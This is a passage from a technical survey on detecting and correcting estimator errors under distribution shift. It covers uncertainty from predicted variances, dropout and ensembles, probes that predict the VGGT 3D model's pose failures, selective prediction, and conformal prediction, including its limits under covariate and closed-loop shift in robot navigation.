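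A few labelled cases, in which the true state is known, can be enough to detect the fault and work out how to correct it. If the true state is 1, the reading should be close to 1, with a variance of 0.25, so a reading of −1 gives a normalised innovation squared (NIS) of 16. A case with a true state of 0 would not help, because the expected reading is 0 with either gain. The labelled cases therefore have to include states for which the old and new observation processes differ. *Diffusion Models in Simulation-Based Inference* (2025) describes using scarce measurements of the true state as one way to correct inference when the simulator is wrong.

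Information about the operating conditions can sometimes replace labels. *MA-SBI* (2026) gives the estimator a short text describing which of four known conditions applies, each of which shifts the simulator's output in a fixed way. On four of five benchmarks, this recovered almost all the accuracy of an ideal correction, without any labelled cases. However, someone must know that the conditions have changed and be able to describe them, so the method would not help with an unnoticed reversal of the sensor.

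## Does an estimator's own confidence reveal its errors?

Many estimators return an uncertainty with each answer, but the most uncertain answers may not be the ones most likely to be wrong. A neural network learns its uncertainty from the same training data as its answers, so when new data differ in a way that makes the answers wrong, the uncertainty can be wrong too.

### Predicted variances

The simplest approach gives a network two outputs, an estimate μ(x) and a variance σ²(x), and minimises the training average of

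(z − μ(x))² / (2σ²(x)) + ½ log σ²(x)

A small variance makes the first term large when the estimate is poor, while a large variance increases the second term. For a given x, the sum is smallest when σ²(x) equals the average squared error of the estimate. The network therefore learns how large its errors usually are for similar observations.

The network in *Monocular Visual Odometry without Calibration or Test-time Optimization* (2025) estimates a camera's rotation and translation, and outputs an uncertainty value u for each. Training minimises L exp(−u) + u for each estimate, where L is its error. This loss is lowest when exp(u) equals the average L, so a larger u means a less reliable pose estimate.

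These averages describe errors under the training conditions, so the variance reported by the Gaussian sensor's estimator stayed at 0.2 after every change. For readings that never occurred in training, both the estimate and its variance are arbitrary, and the variance may be far too small.

### Dropout and ensembles

A predicted variance describes aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from noise in the data. It leaves out epistemic uncertainty, which comes from not knowing the right weights for the network. A full Bayesian treatment would average the predictions from every setting of the weights, giving more influence to settings that fit the training data better. This is impractical for large networks, so researchers use approximations.

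Dropout switches off randomly chosen units during training. In 2016, Gal and Ghahramani proposed leaving it on after training, running the network several times on the same observation, and using the spread of the answers as an approximate Bayesian uncertainty. This spread need not reflect how much training data there was. For example, if 100 units each contribute a hundredth of the answer 0.8x, switching off each unit with probability one half and doubling the rest gives answers with a standard deviation of 0.08|x|, whether the network learned from a hundred examples or a million.

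An ensemble consists of several networks trained separately from different random starting weights. If network i returns the mean μᵢ and variance σᵢ², the combined variance of M networks is

σ̂² = (1/M) Σᵢ [σᵢ² + (μᵢ − μ̂)²]

where μ̂ is the average of the means. The second term is large when the networks disagree, which often happens where training data were scarce. But if every network has learned the formula 0.8x, they all agree, even when the sensor has changed and the formula is outdated. They can also share an error far from the training data, for example because they have the same architecture.

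Predicted variances, dropout and ensembles all calculate uncertainty from the observation and the trained weights. When the Gaussian sensor's gain becomes −1, the distribution of readings stays the same, so these methods do not detect the change.

### How well do uncertainty intervals survive a shift?

*How Reliable is Your Regression Model's Uncertainty Under Real-World Distribution Shifts?* (Gustafsson, Danelljan and Schön, 2023) tests five common uncertainty methods on images, including networks that predict variances, ensembles and quantile regression, but not dropout. It adjusts every method's intervals to cover exactly 90% of a validation set, then measures coverage on test sets.

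One task was to estimate the angle of a chair, which resembles estimating a camera's orientation. When training and testing both used angles from 0 to 90 degrees, coverage was close to 90% for all five methods. Coverage fell sharply when the researchers removed angles between 30 and 60 degrees from training, and it fell further as the gap widened. Removing angles at both ends also reduced coverage sharply. The table shows results from four other tasks.

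| Quantity to estimate | Change between training and test | Coverage of 90% intervals |
|---|---|---|
| Household wealth, from satellite images | different African countries | 82–89% |
| Volume of the heart's left ventricle | contracted in training, filled in testing | 60–80% |
| Area of cell nuclei in tissue | different hospitals | 55–70% for most methods |
| Number of cells in a synthetic image | 50–150 in training, 1–200 in testing | 59% for an ensemble with predicted variances |

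In the cell-counting task, about half of the test range lies inside the training range. If the test counts were spread evenly and coverage inside the training range stayed at 90%, the ensemble's intervals contained the true count only about 27% of the time outside that range. Ensembles still performed best overall on the real-world datasets, so they are a reasonable choice, but their stated coverage is unreliable after a distribution shift.

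Results for 3D models are similarly mixed. *ReVar3R* (2026) estimates the uncertainty of each reconstructed point by perturbing the model's input, and compares this estimate with the model's built-in confidence. On outdoor driving images far from the training data, the rank correlation between uncertainty and error was 0.69 for the perturbation method and 0.48 for the built-in confidence. On ETH3D, with widely separated cameras, the built-in confidence did better, at 0.31 compared with 0.13 for perturbation. These scores concern individual points, and a model can reconstruct many points well while placing a camera badly.

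### Predicting VGGT's failures from its internal features

VGGT, the feed-forward 3D model described earlier, outputs a confidence for each point but not for its camera poses. *Does VGGT Know What It Does Not Know?* (Srinivasan and Nordström, 2026) tested whether the model's internal features contain information about pose errors that is missing from its outputs.

Srinivasan and Nordström tested VGGT on HardMatch, a benchmark of 1,000 deliberately difficult image pairs, including aerial and ground views, different seasons, and drawings matched to photographs. The benchmark's standard filtering left 903 pairs in 97 categories. HardMatch has no true camera poses, but people have marked matching points by hand, typically 11 per pair. For each point marked in one image, VGGT's predicted cameras determine a line in the other image on which the matching point should lie. They counted a pair as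 a failure if the median distance between the points and their lines exceeded 50 pixels, about 5% of the image width. VGGT failed on 34.9% of the pairs.

They trained a linear probe to predict these failures without changing VGGT. The probe works as follows:

1. Run VGGT on a pair and average the features from one layer over each image, then over the two images.
2. Compress the result to 128 numbers, f₁ to f₁₂₈.
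3. Compute the probability of failure as 1 / (1 + exp(−(b + w₁f₁ + … + w₁₂₈f₁₂₈))), with b and the weights fitted to pairs labelled as failures or successes.

They fitted it on some categories and tested it on others, rotating the categories so that each served once as test data.

Their main measure, ROC-AUC, is the area under a curve that plots the share of failures flagged against the share of correct poses flagged at every alarm threshold, so it does not depend on any one threshold. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen failure has a higher risk score than a randomly chosen success, which is the measure Kang and colleagues used for their reliability scores. If two failures score 0.9 and 0.4, and three successes score 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1, the failure scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, so ROC-AUC is 83%, compared with 50% for guessing.

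The table shows ROC-AUC for VGGT and for Pi3, also written π³, which failed on 34.6% of the pairs.

| Score used to predict failure | VGGT | Pi3 |
|---|---|---|
| Model's own point confidence | 79.7% | 62.2% |
| Classifier trained on all the model's outputs | 77.7% | 76.9% |
| Probe on features of the separate images | 65.0% | 66.3% |
| Probe on the last attention layer | 93.5% | 91.7% |
| Own confidence, most confident half of pairs | 69.9% | 52.8% |
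| Probe, most confident half of pairs | 90.0% | 92.7% |

With an alarm threshold of 0.5, the probe caught about 276 of VGGT's 315 failures and raised about 74 false alarms. Using VGGT's own confidence to flag about the same number of pairs caught only 215 failures and raised 135 false alarms. A classifier trained on all of VGGT's outputs still did worse than the probe, so labels alone do not explain the probe's advantage.

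One pair of photographs showed the same gate from the air and from the ground. VGGT's confidence was higher for this pair than for about 74% of the pairs, yet its lines missed the marked points by 141 pixels. The probe gave this pair a failure probability of 0.83, but it did not detect another high-confidence failure, in which one photograph was an extreme close-up.

VGGT's confidence may be a poor guide to pose errors because the model was trained to identify points that are hard to locate, not to indicate whether the two cameras are positioned correctly relative to each other.

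Several controls make it unlikely that the probe's performance is an artefact. When Srinivasan and Nordström shuffled the labels, ROC-AUC fell to 51.6%, and a classifier using only image size and shape scored 49.8%. When they moved the failure threshold to 10, 20 or 100 pixels, the probe still scored between 91.1% and 92.9%, far above VGGT's confidence. Removing pairs whose predicted cameras nearly coincide, which can make the lines unreliable, hardly changed the result.

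Evidence of failure appears partway through the layers that combine the two images. Probes on the encoder, which processes each image separately, never scored above 65.2%. Probes on the combining layers scored between 63% and 66% up to block 10, then 81% after block 12 and 93% after block 15. Bratulić and colleagues could recover the geometry between two views from about layers 12 to 14, so if the studies number their layers alike, the evidence of failure appears at about the same stage as the geometry. Pi3 showed a similar rise, starting after its 21st decoder block.

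In VGGT, failure can also be detected without training a probe. The similarity between the two images' average features in the last block predicts failure with a ROC-AUC of 83.7%. In Pi3, the ROC-AUC of the same measure stays below 69%, so this method may not work for other models.

### Does the probe work on other datasets?

Srinivasan and Nordström applied the HardMatch probe, without retraining, to photographs of landmarks (PhotoTourism) and rooms (ScanNet). Both datasets have true camera poses. The last column shows results for a probe trained on other scenes from the test dataset.

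| Test and definition of failure | Failures | HardMatch probe | VGGT's confidence | Probe trained on this dataset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PhotoTourism, rotation error above 15° | 22 of 1,262 | 97.5% | 90.6% | 89.1% |
| ScanNet, rotation error above 5° | 32 of 1,500 | 79.5% | 58.7% | 82.3% |
| ScanNet, pose error above 15° | 115 of 1,500 | 44.2% | 63.6% | 91.0% |

On PhotoTourism, VGGT failed mostly on pairs of photographs that barely overlapped, so the probe might only have been detecting low overlap. But among pairs with almost no overlap, the probe still scored 89.5%, compared with 75.7% when the true amount of overlap was used to predict failure. These figures are uncertain because there were few failures.

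The last row shows that the probe itself can fail under a shift. The probe trained on HardMatch failures did slightly worse than guessing on ScanNet, where the failures were of a different kind. Nearly all of the ScanNet failures were errors in the direction of movement between cameras, mostly when the cameras were close together. A displacement of a few centimetres changes the images so little that its direction is hard to determine. VGGT's features did contain the relevant information, because a probe trained on ScanNet reached 91.0%.

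A probe is learned from labelled failures, so, like the estimator it checks, it may fail on data unlike its training data. Anyone using the probe in a new setting needs to know whether VGGT's failures there resemble the ones the probe was trained on. Giving VGGT more images may help more than improving the confidence score. On 2,304 PhotoTourism pairs, the share of rotation errors above 5 degrees fell from 3.6% with two input images to 0.3% with 16. With four or more images, the probe was no longer clearly better than VGGT's own confidence.

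### Answering only the reliable cases

A selective prediction system returns only the estimates whose reliability scores are above a threshold and abstains on the other cases. When it abstains, a robot could take another photograph or use a slower method.

Among the half of HardMatch pairs that the probe ranked most reliable, 3.8% were failures, compared with 12.4% for the half ranked most reliable by VGGT's confidence. That is 17 failures instead of 56 among about 450 accepted pairs. Averaged over every possible share of pairs to keep, the probe closed about 70% of the gap between VGGT's confidence and a perfect ranking.

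A better ranking is useful only if there is something better to do with the rejected cases. Srinivasan and Nordström tried a learned choice that sent each pair either to VGGT or to LoMa, the newer feature matcher in the earlier comparison with geometry. They scored each method by averaging the share of accurate pairs over error limits up to 10 pixels. VGGT alone scored 19.9% and LoMa alone scored 50.8%. The learned choice scored 51.1%, and a perfect choice for every pair would have scored only 52.1%. LoMa was almost always at least as good as VGGT, so using it for every pair was nearly optimal.

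The failure rate among accepted cases can also change after a shift. Gustafsson and colleagues scored images by either predicted variance or how unusual their features were, and set thresholds that accepted 95% of validation images. The feature-based scores worked comparatively well, but the accepted predictions were still overconfident on many datasets.

### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction uses labelled cases to turn any estimator's answers into regions with a guaranteed coverage. To obtain regions that miss the true state at most a fraction α of the time, it proceeds as follows:

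1. Set aside n labelled cases that the estimator did not train on.
2. Give each case a score, such as the distance between the estimate and the true state.
3. Sort the scores and find the k-th smallest, q, where k is (n + 1)(1 − α) rounded up.
4. For a new observation, return every state within distance q of the estimate.

The guarantee requires the calibration cases and the new case to be exchangeable, meaning that reordering them would not change their joint probability. Independent draws from one distribution meet this condition. Exchangeability makes the new score equally likely to have any rank among all n + 1 scores. With 99 calibration cases and α = 0.1, k is 90, so the new score is no larger than q with probability at least 90%. The guarantee holds however inaccurate the estimator is, though a poor estimator produces large regions.

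For the Gaussian sensor, a large calibration set gives the interval 0.8x ± 0.74. If the gain becomes −1, the new cases are no longer exchangeable with the calibration cases, and the interval contains the true state only 31% of the time.

Dolgov (2026), in *Unreasonable Confidence from Simulator Misspecification*, measured this loss for networks that estimate a spacecraft's pose. Dolgov trained the networks on 28,000 synthetic images and tested them on photographs of a physical model of the spacecraft under diffuse light or a harsh artificial sun. In one version, training changed only a small output network on top of fixed, pretrained image features. In the other, it also changed the last stage of the feature network. Dolgov used 1,000 synthetic images to calibrate regions that should contain the true rotation 90% of the time, and repeated each experiment three times.

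| | Synthetic images | Diffuse light | Harsh light |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed features, mean rotation error | 60° | 101° | 115° |
| Fixed features, coverage | 89–90% | 64–71% | 53–59% |
| Last stage retrained, mean rotation error | 18° | 67° | 88° |
| Last stage retrained, coverage | 89–90% | 21–27% | 9–13% |

The more accurate network had much lower coverage on real photographs because its regions were smaller. Its regions allowed errors of about 26 to 31 degrees, while the less accurate network's regions contained more than 40% of all possible orientations. Restoring 90% coverage under harsh light would have required regions containing about 78% of all orientations, which would be almost useless for navigation. Adapting the retrained network to unlabelled real images reduced its errors, but coverage under harsh light was still only 11% to 20%, including in versions trained with varied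 lighting. These are simple estimators with large errors, so better ones may lose less coverage.

The guarantee also holds only on average across cases. Even on synthetic images, the position regions contained the true position for 92.9% of the nearest fifth of spacecraft but only 80.9% of the farthest fifth.

### Correcting for a known shift

*Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (2019) adapts the method to a change in how often each kind of observation occurs. It gives calibration case i the weight

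w(xᵢ) = p_new(xᵢ) / p_cal(xᵢ)

where p_cal and p_new are the distributions of observations during calibration and use. The new case also receives a weight, but its score is unknown, so the method treats it as infinite. It then divides all the weights by their sum and takes the smallest q for which scores up to q have a total weight of at least 1 − α.

Suppose 80 of 100 calibration photographs show daytime scenes, with errors below 1 metre, and 20 show night scenes, with errors spread evenly between 1 and 11 metres. Ignoring small-sample corrections, q is 6 metres. If half of the new photographs show night scenes, this region covers only 75% of them. Weighting each daytime calibration photograph by 0.5/0.8 = 0.625 and each night one by 0.5/0.2 = 2.5 raises q to 9 metres and restores 90% coverage.

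Weighting lets a few heavily weighted cases determine the result. *Conformal Predictive Systems Under Covariate Shift* (2024) describes the resulting loss of effective sample size, which makes coverage more variable. By the usual formula, (Σw)²/Σw², these 100 photographs have an effective sample size of 64. If only two of them showed night scenes, a new night photograph would have 20% of the total weight. The calibration photographs would have the other 80%, which is too little for a 90% region, so the method would return every possible pose. This happens whenever the calibration cases have less than 1 − α of the weight, as *Sketched Calibration for Conformal Prediction under Covariate Shift* (2026) states.

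*KMM-CP* (2026) explains that the coverage guarantee for weighted intervals holds only if p(z|x) stays the same and every new observation lies within the calibration support. Most shifts in hidden-state problems change p(z|x). For example, when the Gaussian sensor's prior mean moves to 3, weighting the readings leaves the interval at 0.8x ± 0.74, because the calibration errors do not depend on x. But the estimates become 0.6 too low on average, and coverage falls to 62%.

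The second condition is also hard to meet when moving from simulation to reality. Dolgov notes that the synthetic and real spacecraft images barely overlap, which leaves little basis for calculating the weights.

### When acting on an estimate changes the next observation

A robot's estimates determine where it moves, and therefore what it observes next. If it overlooks a chair, it may drive towards the chair and see it from an angle that was rare during calibration. The distribution of its observations can therefore shift even if the room and camera stay the same. In *Perceive With Confidence*, Dixit, Mei and colleagues (2024) call this closed-loop distribution shift.

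Dixit and colleagues calibrated for the worst position in each room. Calibrating on the robot's own routes does not solve the problem, because calibration changes the robot's estimates and therefore its routes. The hidden state was the location of the chairs, and a pretrained network estimated a box around each one from depth data. The researchers simulated 400 rooms with one to five chairs and checked the network's boxes from a fixed set of 2,000 positions. They scored each room by the smallest enlargement that made the boxes enclose the visible chairs from every position. They then used conformal prediction to choose an enlargement of 0.75 metres, which was intended to be sufficient in at least 85% of new rooms.

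Each room counts as one calibration case, so the robot can choose any route through the tested positions without affecting the guarantee. A simpler method that averaged errors over positions gave an enlargement of only 0.05 metres. Averages are inadequate because a robot makes many observations during one trip. If each observation had an independent 15% chance of missing part of a chair, the chance of at least one miss in ten observations would be 80%.

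The researchers tested both methods in 100 new simulated rooms, then changed how strongly the route planner favoured heading for the goal.

| Calibration and planner | Rooms with a missed obstacle | Rooms with a collision |
|---|---|---|
| Average position, original planner | 54% | 14% |
| Average position, changed planner | 64% | 2% |
| Worst position, original planner | 0% | 0% |
| Worst position, changed planner | 2% | 0% |

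Enlarging every box by so much could block the robot's path. To avoid this, the system treats an area as occupied only if it falls inside an enlarged box in every observation so far. In a room where the calibration holds, each enlarged box contains the visible part of its chair, so the overlap between a chair's boxes does too. Even so, the robot reached its goal slightly less often than with the less cautious methods.

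In 30 real room layouts, the robot avoided collisions in 90% of trials with worst-position calibration. With average calibration, it missed an obstacle in every trial and collided in half. The 90% is consistent with the guaranteed 85%, though 30 trials are too few to confirm the guarantee. The guarantee assumes that obstacles stay still and that new rooms come from the same distribution as the calibration rooms. It covers shifts caused by the robot's route, but not those caused by moving to a different kind of building.

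Estimates can also affect later inputs without changing the robot's route. The particle filter of Quemada-Torres and colleagues uses its current position estimate to choose the reference photographs for its next estimate. During one episode of aliasing, this kept the estimate close to the true position while a method without memory jumped to a similar-looking place. If the estimate had already been in the wrong place, the same mechanism could have kept it there. The filter also assigns the same uncertainty to every pose from its 3D model, so it cannot give less weight to a pose that the model's features suggest is wrong.
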